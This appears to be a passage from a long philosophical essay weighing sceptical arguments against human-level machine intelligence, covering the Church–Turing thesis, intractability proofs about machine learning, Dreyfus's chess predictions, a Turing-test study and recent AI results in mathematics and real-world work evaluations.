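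This is right as far as it goes, and knowing how a machine works may also help to predict its mistakes. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that outperform people in advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at problems for young children, or that answer a question in one wording and struggle with it in another. Such failures suggest that a system's methods are less general than its best results imply, but they are evidence only about particular systems. Maudlin was discussing whether to call a present-day computer intelligent, and his argument sets no limit on how well a future one could perform.

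### How much a difference is worth

A sceptic could concede that a difference proves nothing but still argue that it makes human-level machines less likely. This argument is more reasonable, and its strength depends on how much more likely we are to see the difference if the sceptic is right than if she is wrong.

For example, suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that computers can reach human level. She then learns that computers work differently from brains in some respect. She thinks she was certain to find such a difference if computers cannot reach human level, and 95% likely to find one if they can, because engineers build with different materials and for different purposes. She would therefore expect to see the difference in 95 out of 100 cases in which computers can reach human level, and in all 100 out of 100 in which they cannot. So the probability that they can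 falls from 50% to 95 out of 195, or about 49%.

A long record of failure would be stronger evidence that computers cannot reach human level. Suppose such a record is 40% likely if they can, since the problem might just be hard, and 90% likely if they cannot. The same calculation then gives a probability of 40 out of 130, or about 31%, that they can.

| Illustrative evidence | Likely if computers can | Likely if they cannot | Probability that they can, starting from 50% |
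|---|---|---|---|
| A difference in how they work | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| A long record of failure | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Nobody has measured these percentages, and other people would choose different ones. The comparison is still useful because it shows why a striking difference can be very weak evidence. To be stronger evidence, the difference must be one we would not expect to find if computers could reach human level. A sceptic can argue that it meets this condition by connecting it to some task that people perform. That connection is a weaker version of the bridging premise that a proof would need.

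Collecting more differences would add much to her weak evidence only if they were independent of one another. Twenty independent differences, each with the same percentages as the first, would lower the probability from 50% to about 26%. But most of the differences are not independent. Anyone who knows that a computer is an electronic device can predict that it has no blood, no hormones, no childhood and no fear of death, so after the first of these differences, the others add almost nothing.

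How strongly past failures count as evidence also depends on what people tried. If the machines of 1950 had too little storage to hold a conversation, they would have failed even if computers in general could succeed, so their failure is very weak evidence that computers can't. Churchland and Churchland gave more relevant evidence when they doubted that programs built from explicit rules would ever think. They pointed out that, despite years of work, those programs had done badly at tasks that brains perform quickly. They took this as evidence against one way of designing machines and expected that machines designed more like brains might do better.

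The starting probability matters too. After the same record of failure, someone who began at 90% would still be at 80%, while someone who began at 10% would be at about 5%. The critics' arguments do not establish where to begin. If a sceptic's proof fails, anyone who relied on it should return to what they would have thought without it, which may not be very hopeful. Turing admitted that he had no "very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that if he had, he would not have taken such trouble over the mistakes in other people's arguments.

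## Could a computer in principle reproduce human behaviour?

Some critics of the sceptics claim that a computer could in principle reproduce everything a person does, and think this gives them the positive argument that Turing lacked. They often cite the Church–Turing thesis, but it doesn't support the claim. If it did, no difference between minds and computers could keep computers below human level. A much simpler argument does support the claim, but its conclusion is so weak that a sceptic can accept it and concede almost nothing.

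### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

The thesis is about effective methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions that make a method effective:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
2. Anyone who follows it without error gets the result after a finite number of steps.
3. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
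4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

For example, a clerk can find out whether a formula of logic is true in every case by writing out and checking a row for each combination of true and false. A formula built from three basic statements needs 8 rows. One built from fifty needs about 10^15, so a clerk who checked one row a second would take about 36 million years. The method is still effective, because limits on the clerk's time and paper don't affect what can be done in principle.

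A function pairs each input with one output. According to the Church–Turing thesis, if there is an effective method for working out the values of a function, a Turing machine can compute that function. The converse is easy to show, since a Turing machine's table is a list of instructions that a clerk could follow.

Logicians disagree about whether anyone could prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Turing wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". The evidence for the thesis is still strong. Turing machines can carry out every effective method that anyone has examined, and several very different definitions of calculation pick out the same functions. In 1936 Turing also analysed how a human clerk, then called a "computer", calculates. She can recognise only a finite number of symbols, take in a limited part of the page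 at once, and be in one of a finite number of "states of mind". He argued that, on these assumptions, a Turing machine could do her work.

### The Church–Turing fallacy

Copeland coined the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a mechanism.
2. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a mechanism does.
3. Therefore a Turing machine can compute whatever the brain does.

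The second step misstates the thesis, which concerns only what a clerk can do by rote. A mechanism might have basic operations that no clerk could perform with paper and pencil. The thesis leaves open whether any such mechanism exists and whether the brain is one.

Churchland and Churchland made this mistake when they wrote that a standard computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, points out that this is false. The halting function follows a definite rule, giving 1 if a program eventually stops and 0 if it does not, yet no Turing machine can compute it.

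Sceptics have made the mistake too. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Searle, who thought "Church's thesis" trivially implied that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain. He denied that the simulation would understand anything, but the thesis doesn't establish that such a simulation is possible.

The AI researcher Allen Newell argued that because every attempt to define a general machine had led to the same set of functions, no machine could compute any others. But Church, Turing and the others were defining effective methods, which a human clerk could carry out by following rules. Their agreement is good evidence about the limits of such a clerk, but it does not show that all machines share those limits.

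Piccinini also examined more careful arguments, including one by the philosopher Judson Webb that everything people do is an effective procedure. Webb assumed that a person has only a finite number of internal states and can tell apart only a finite number of situations, and that each combination of state and situation determines what she does next. Turing had made similar assumptions about a clerk at work, because a clerk who confused two states of mind would get her sums wrong. Piccinini objects that this reason does not apply to a person who is not calculating. Neuroscientists usually describe neurons with continuous quantities, which have infinitely many possible values.

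Dennett argued that a good theory of the mind has to divide each task among ever stupider helpers, until it is broken down into steps that "any fool can do". Such steps are effective, so a Turing machine can carry them out. Piccinini agrees that the mind's parts must not be intelligent, but denies that they have to carry out steps in a procedure. A stomach, for example, has no intelligent parts and digests a meal without following instructions.

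Piccinini concludes that only research on the brain can show whether it computes. That seems right, but a computer might reproduce what a brain does even if the brain does not compute. Showing that a computer could do this requires either a claim about physical systems in general or an argument that does not depend on how the brain works.

### Can a Turing machine simulate any physical system?

The physical Church–Turing thesis concerns physical systems in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a careful version, which it names after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The accuracy qualification is needed because, as Deutsch pointed out, a machine that moves in separate steps can't perfectly match a system that varies continuously. It may still come as close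 as anyone likes, for example by calculating a neuron's voltage in smaller and smaller time steps.

If a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, then it can simulate a brain. Piccinini rejects this bold thesis about physical systems, partly because no Turing machine can generate a truly random process. He adds that the thesis would be useless for explaining the mind, since it would apply just as well to any other physical system. He finds it plausible that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical computing device can, but this more modest thesis covers the brain only if the brain is a computing device.

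Neither objection matters much to an engineer. Someone building a machine to do what a brain does can use a technique that also works for the weather. No program can predict a random event, but one connected to a source of random numbers can produce such events with the right probabilities.

The best everyday evidence for the bold thesis is that scientists routinely use computers to approximate systems whose equations nobody can solve exactly. The logician Robin Gandy also gave an argument about machines that move in separate steps without randomness. He assumed that their parts cannot be smaller than a certain size and that signals cannot travel faster than a certain speed. In one step, then, each part can be affected only by the limited number of parts that fit nearby. A clerk could therefore work out what each part does next, and so what the whole machine does. Gandy's argument does not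 cover continuous systems, so it does not apply to the brain if continuous change is essential to how the brain works.

There are also reasons for doubt. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that waves obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. Some theorists have described computers that would use gravity's effect on time to answer questions no Turing machine can settle, and they maintain that accepted physics does not forbid such a device.

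Toby Cubitt and colleagues found another kind of limit. They proved that no program can determine, for every idealised quantum material of the kind they studied, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt concedes that their models are somewhat artificial. But a computer can sometimes simulate a system even if no program can answer every question about it. For example, one Turing machine can imitate another step by step, although no program can always tell whether the imitated machine will ever stop.

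The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis as an open question. The case for it seems stronger for brains than for all of physics. Brains are small, and Piccinini sees little reason to believe that they have the exotic resources that designs for more powerful machines rely on. This is a good reason to expect that a computer could simulate a brain, but it would not persuade Penrose, who thinks the brain depends on undiscovered physics.

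### Every finite function is computable

Another argument avoids the physics of the brain altogether:

1. In a lifetime, a person can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs and produce only finitely many distinguishable outputs.
2. A finite table could therefore list every possible history of inputs, with something the person might do next beside each one.
3. Some Turing machine can follow any given finite table.
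4. Therefore some Turing machine would behave as the person might.

Suppose a person's senses deliver a billion bits of information per second, which is a generous estimate. Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, so in that time she receives at most 2.5 × 10^18 bits. The number of possible lifetimes of sensory input is 2 raised to that power, which is enormous but finite.

Piccinini's objection to Webb does not apply here, because this argument depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, and there can be any number of states in between. The table only has to contain something the person might do, so it does not need to include differences too small for anyone to detect, even if they might change what she does. In a typed conversation, there are no such differences between messages, because a keyboard has a fixed number of keys.

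The argument works even if the brain does something that no Turing machine can compute. For example, no program can compute the halting function for every program. But for the first million programs on a numbered list, the answers are a million ones and zeros, and some very simple program prints those digits. That program exists even if nobody will ever know which of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences is the right one. So a proof that a function is computable may not help anyone find a program that computes it.

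Nor could anyone build the table. Take an alphabet of 30 symbols, enough for the letters, a space and three punctuation marks. A table with a reply to every possible text needs one entry for each:

| Length of text | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| 10 characters | 6 × 10^14 |
| 55 characters | 2 × 10^81 |
| 1,000 characters | 10^1477 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom stored one entry, the table would run out of atoms at 55 characters, which is shorter than most newspaper sentences.

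Showing that human behaviour is computable therefore proves little, because a sceptic can agree that some Turing machine would talk like a person and still deny that anyone will ever have a computer that does. The claim worth arguing about is that some such program is small enough to store, fast enough to answer in time, and possible for someone to find.

### Small enough and fast enough

Most functions cannot be computed by a small program. For example, there are 2^(10^1477) functions that assign yes or no to each text of 1,000 characters, because each of the 10^1477 texts can get either answer. A program that fits in a million gigabytes is a string of at most 8 × 10^15 bits, and there are fewer than 2^(8 × 10^15 + 1) such strings. Each program computes at most one of the functions, so nearly all of them have no program of that size. If human behaviour were like a function picked at random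 from this collection, no real computer could reproduce it.

But human behaviour comes from the brain, which has about 10^15 connections. If a few bytes are enough to describe each one, the full description takes up a few million gigabytes, which a large data centre can store. The instructions for growing a brain are shorter still. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. A genome has no effect without a cell, and a baby needs years of experience before she can talk. Even so, these figures make it likely that human abilities have a compact description, unless the brain depends on physics that no program can simulate. The physical thesis therefore affects how large the program must be, even if it doesn't affect whether one exists.

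To reproduce human behaviour, a computer would also have to be fast enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "extended" thesis, that if any device computes a function in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time T^k, where k is some fixed number for each problem. With k = 2, a task that took the device 1,000 steps would take the Turing machine about a million. Quantum computers may disprove this thesis, but researchers still debate whether they do. If brains gained speed in the same way, an ordinary computer might be too slow to match them, but engineers could try to build a quantum computer that was fast enough.

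The remaining problem is finding the program, and much of the current dispute is about this. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates well-known doubts about language models into the terms of computer science. Surprisingly many turn out to be claims that a language model could not learn the right program from a feasible amount of data, though some sound like claims that no program could reproduce human behaviour or that no neural network could represent such a program.

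### A proof about learning from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that building a human-like or human-level system by machine learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30.

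They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something people do in it, and the examples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program she produces must not exceed a given size, and some program of that size is certain to be good enough. It has to satisfy this condition:

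P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might display in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might display four of them in any situation. Random guessing would then succeed 0.39% of the time. If describing a situation takes n = 1,000 bits and the program must beat guessing by 1/n, it has to succeed only about 0.49% of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

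Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no tractable method meets even this standard. They start from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each consist of a string x and a single bit y. She also receives a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts y from x every time, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that telling which is true is intractable. The proof then runs:

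1. Suppose there is a tractable method, M, that solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would be a tractable solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so M cannot exist.

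They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that present systems are at best "decoys". They also rule out building a mind in pieces, because if making the pieces and joining them were tractable, making the whole would be tractable too.

The result assumes that certain problems have no fast solution, even for programs that can make random choices. Most computer scientists accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it. It would be false if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, but whether P equals NP is still unknown. The proof of the result also has a more serious weakness.

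### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the weakness in the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program can sample. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result. The proof shows that no tractable method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but cannot be learned from examples.

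To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but neural networks have learned to do it. The same reasoning would imply that it is intractable even to learn whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

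Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and asked very little of her program. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works for every source of examples, so, as Guerzhoy rightly says, the result is no longer a lower limit. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. This is hard to believe, since a chatbot only has to give sensible answers more often than a random string of letters would.

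Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can use. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely type strings that break every rule of grammar. Computer scientists call a method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others its inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved there is a bias good enough for learning human behaviour in general. He also accepts the more modest part of van Rooij and colleagues' case, that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

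Their definition is also limited because it counts a program's behaviour as a success only if people might behave that way too. A machine would fail by this standard if it solved an engineering problem with a design no person would think of, even though it might be doing the engineer's job well.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm with paper and pencil. Human behaviour would then include the outputs of every algorithm, some of which cannot be predicted from examples. Turing meant his small program for the Manchester computer, which returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, as an example. He doubted that anyone could work out its rules from its outputs even in a thousand years.

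Later writers have extended this into an argument about the brain, called "Turing's wager". They reason that if nobody can discover the rules of such a small program by watching it, nobody will discover the rules of something as complicated as a brain. Turing used the example only to show that people may search for laws of behaviour and miss them, and the argument about the brain does not follow from it. Size alone does not determine how hard a program's rules are to discover, since a short program can be written to conceal its rules and a much larger one can be easy to predict. Scientists can also examine a brain directly, whereas Turing's challenge allowed people to see only the program's answers.

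Guerzhoy discusses an extreme version of the difficulty, in which a woman encrypts messages by combining them with a secret list of random digits that she uses only once. No learning method can predict what she will write if the data leave out the list. But her colleagues can't predict it either, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for that. To match her, a machine needs to be able to encrypt a message when given the list, which is easy. Guerzhoy adds that people usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation because their working memory is limited. Examples that include those steps may be much easier to learn from.

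To repair the proof, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn from examples and necessary for performing at human level, and nobody has yet found one.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Proofs of intractability usually concern the worst case. They show that no fast method solves every example of a problem, but many examples may still be easy. Suppose a host has a set of conditions about who comes to her party and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. If each condition offers two options, such as "Ann comes or Bob stays away", the problem is easy. Once she decides that Ann is not coming, Bob has to stay away, which may in turn decide whether Carol comes, and a program can work through these consequences quickly. If conditions can offer three options, ruling one out still leaves a choice, so the number of combinations to check can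 multiply. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such set of conditions.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the example of a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two hidden units and one output unit. They proved that deciding whether such a network can classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, which means that the problem has no fast general solution unless P equals NP. Developers can nevertheless train vastly larger networks, because their examples are not the worst possible ones and the network does not have to classify every one correctly. The paper draws a narrower lesson, which supports Landgrebe and Smith's point that training may not find suitable settings for a network even if they exist, so computability alone does not guarantee that training will succeed.

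The same caution applies to mathematics. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) observes that the argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult treats it as a problem with infinitely many instances. A mathematician only needs proofs of particular statements, and the underlying theorem does not establish how hard those will be to find.

An engineer who wants a human-level machine needs to succeed only once, not find a method that works for every imaginable kind of mind. Evolution has already produced a physical system that performs at human level, and Guerzhoy uses this fact against the intractability arguments. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable on the assumption that P does not equal NP, then either the assumption is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks doubting the assumption is more reasonable.

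He overlooks a simpler explanation. Evolution did not have to solve a general problem, and the case it solved may have been one of the easier ones. If so, P can still differ from NP, evolution did not need an exponentially unlikely event to succeed, and proofs about the worst case do not apply to the case evolution solved.

Evolution's success is weaker evidence about what engineers can achieve. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Engineers might be unable to carry out a search on that scale, although they can avoid some of the work by studying brains and learning from what people have written. Evolution's success on Earth also does not show that such success is common, because people could not have existed to ask about their origins on a planet where it had failed.

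A closer comparison is a child, who learns to talk within a few years from what she hears and does. A learner with the right starting tendencies can therefore learn from a feasible amount of experience. The child's tendencies came from evolution, and no known theorem settles whether engineers can find a starting point that works as well.

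## What machines have done where a difference was said to stop them

Sceptics have predicted that computers would never do particular things, and anyone can check those predictions, even without a theorem, against what computers have since done.

When Gertrude Ederle swam the English Channel in 1926, she disproved the widespread belief that no woman could do it, whatever people had said about women's bodies. If she had given up halfway, people would have learned only that she failed that day. Her success also didn't show that she could win at tennis. Similarly, one computer that does a task refutes the claim that no computer can do it. If a computer fails, that shows only that this machine, running this program, did not do the task. Even a computer that succeeds at one task may be far from human level across all the tasks that require thought.

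When a computer does something a sceptic said it could not do, at least one of the beliefs behind her claim is wrong, but the success does not show which. Suppose she believes that translating a poem well takes understanding and that no computer understands anything. If a computer then translates a poem well, she may decide that the computer understands, or that good translation never needed understanding. Either way, she can no longer use the two beliefs together to argue that there are things computers cannot do.

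When a machine does something a critic said it could not do, the success counts only if the machine did the work itself and the task was the one the critic had in mind. People often dispute both points.

### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus mocked this prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one well-known program, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT.

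Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had not predicted that none would ever play well. That seems fair, though people often tell this story as if the game had refuted him. But he had also described a difference between how good players and programs choose moves. A good player first notices that one part of the board looks promising, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through particular moves, which he called "counting out". A program had to rely on counting out from the start.

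The number of possible sequences of chess moves grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30^6, or roughly 730 million, ways to play the next six moves (three by each side). But a program can skip most of them. If it finds one reply that ruins a move it is considering, it can reject the move without examining the remaining replies. In the best case, this cuts the number of final positions it has to examine from 730 million to about 54,000. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

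Dreyfus was right that people don't play chess by examining millions of positions, but this difference did not limit how well a computer could play. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining far fewer positions. It could examine fewer because its neural network was good at judging which moves were worth examining, which is closer to the way Dreyfus said people zero in on a move.

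But chess does little to answer Dreyfus's deeper worry. Everything that matters in a game is on the board, so a chess program never has to realise that an outside fact is relevant, as a jockey's grief might be to a race. Recognising faces is a better test, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look like a particular person. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, recall that Papert, in his reply to Dreyfus, distinguished a "Turing barrier", which is an absolute limit on what any finite machine can do (like the halting problem), from a "theory barrier", which comes from what people do not yet know. They argue that Dreyfus kept confusing the two, and that face recognition looked like a Turing barrier in 1965 but turned out to be a theory barrier.

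This is a good criticism of his reasoning. Machines have overcome supposed barriers before, which is a reason to distrust the next one somebody announces, but it doesn't prove that they will overcome all the remaining ones.

Dreyfus was a much better judge of the methods of his day. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in each he found quick success on simple problems followed by growing difficulty on harder ones. Programs built from explicit rules followed this pattern for decades. By the mid-1980s some could recommend antibiotics, but none could follow an ordinary conversation. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules, but this did not lead to a program that could talk about everyday life as people do. The programs that eventually managed this had learned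 from examples. Dreyfus was right to doubt rule-based programs, but he had not shown a limit on computers in general.

### Five minutes of conversation

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of this game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant spent five minutes in two simultaneous typed conversations, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen tested two separate groups and registered their plans before collecting the data.

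The study tested four programs. If participants couldn't tell people from programs, they would pick the program as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. They picked LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the people it competed with. The other two programs served as a baseline. Participants picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's remarks back into questions, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

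The two baseline programs, GPT-4o and ELIZA, did about equally badly in the game, although GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could do neither. So the game measures how human a program seems in a short chat, and one program can be far more capable than another without seeming more human. GPT-4.5's success is therefore limited evidence of its general ability, but it refutes the claim that no computer could pass for a person in a five-minute typed conversation.

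The result also damages an argument by Landgrebe and Smith, one premise of which was that no known method could solve the problems a computer would face in passing for a person. A known method was enough for at least five minutes, since GPT-4.5 is a transformer, a design published in 2017. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they meant conversations of any length, and that five minutes between strangers leaves out most of what makes conversation difficult. That is true, and someone who has known a colleague for years would be much harder to fool. But they would then need a reason, other than the number of possible conversations, why a program that can manage five minutes must fail in a conversation lasting hours.

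Searle loses nothing here, since he granted from the beginning that a program's answers might be perfect.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical insight is a harder case, because Penrose and others have regarded it as the clearest example of something people have and computers lack. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula, written li(x), that estimates how many primes lie below x. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498, so it is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above about 2,657 the error is less than

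√x · ln x / 8π

which for a million comes to about 550. People had checked this for enormous numbers but could not prove that it always holds.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis properly, that the code runs, that it proves exactly this statement and not an easier one, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that found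 the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's announcement, in which he describes Claude's share of the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

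Alpöge gave one example. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. One proof counts how many times a polynomial has the same root, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Claude suggested getting the same effect by chaining together many constructions called theta lifts. A sum over the numbers up to X would need √X of them, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

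Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied ideas that surprised him. His account makes it hard to believe that the crucial insight was his, as a sceptic might claim. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody else watched the work.

The proof does not affect the Gödel arguments, because they concern truths that a given system cannot prove, and Lean's system can prove this one. Even a very simple program could eventually have found the proof by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and running the checker on each until one passed, though this would have taken vastly longer than the age of the universe.

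The proof weakens the practical half of Penrose's case, that a machine without uncomputable insight would sooner or later show its lack of understanding. Alpöge's timeline runs from early October to 16 November, and blind search cannot explain a proof found that quickly. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If a person had made Claude's contributions, everyone would have called them insight. Penrose could still say that Claude had no insight, but he would then have to accept that much first-rate mathematics does not require it.

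### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from a month earlier had raised fewer questions about who did the thinking. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of the party host whose conditions each offer three options. With n possible guests there are 2^n guest lists, so checking them all for 100 guests takes about 10^30 tries. Computer scientists had found better methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially with the number of guests. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a fixed number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

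In October 2026 AI models at two companies refuted it independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a statement of how the work was done: an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the refutation that OpenAI announced on 26 October. Leaving out a factor that matters less, its algorithm takes about

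2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so eventually the exponent is smaller than cn for any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2^16, one half when n is 2^256, and one sixteenth when n is 2^65,536. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the guests and conditions in the party example), so it has no practical use. Fortnow adds that the algorithm does nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and he does not think it comes close to giving fast algorithms for all such problems.

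None of that matters as evidence about originality. Experts had looked for such an algorithm for 27 years, and many had come to believe that none existed. The result contradicts Lovelace's remark that a machine cannot originate anything, unless "originate" means something other than producing an idea that nobody had. People formulated the problem and wrote the mathematics Claude learned from, but the same is true of every human mathematician's work.

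The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a claim that no computer could do something. Its supporters stated it precisely, called it a hypothesis, and worked out what would follow if it were true, which is more care than most sceptics about machine intelligence have taken. But their best evidence was that nobody had found a faster method, and they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Work that machines still do badly

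The successes alone give a distorted picture. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night in October, with solutions to 372 major open problems, but notes that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Williams suggests that the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

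In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that standard tests overstate how well AI would do at real jobs. The tests often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. The research group Epoch AI therefore gave models some of its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to collect background information and use tools, and Epoch judged the results as it would judge a colleague's work. In October the two leading models averaged 65% of the available marks.

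*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two best on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None met the standard for an employee on any task. The top two scored about the same on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the real tasks. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

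These results may not show a failure to reach human level, since Epoch hires specialists and most people would not meet its standard either. Two of the models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The kind of mistake the models made is more informative than their scores. They had trouble recognising which of their findings mattered, which is the problem Dreyfus described, and this is surprising in systems that can do original mathematics. One possible explanation is that proofs can be checked automatically. A model can try thousands of ideas and discard those that fail, but a proof checker such as Lean cannot detect that a report has buried its main point. On this explanation, the gap comes from a shortage of good feedback, which people could reduce, whereas Dreyfus would attribute it to the models having nothing at stake. The results fit both explanations and do not establish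 a limit on what later machines can do.

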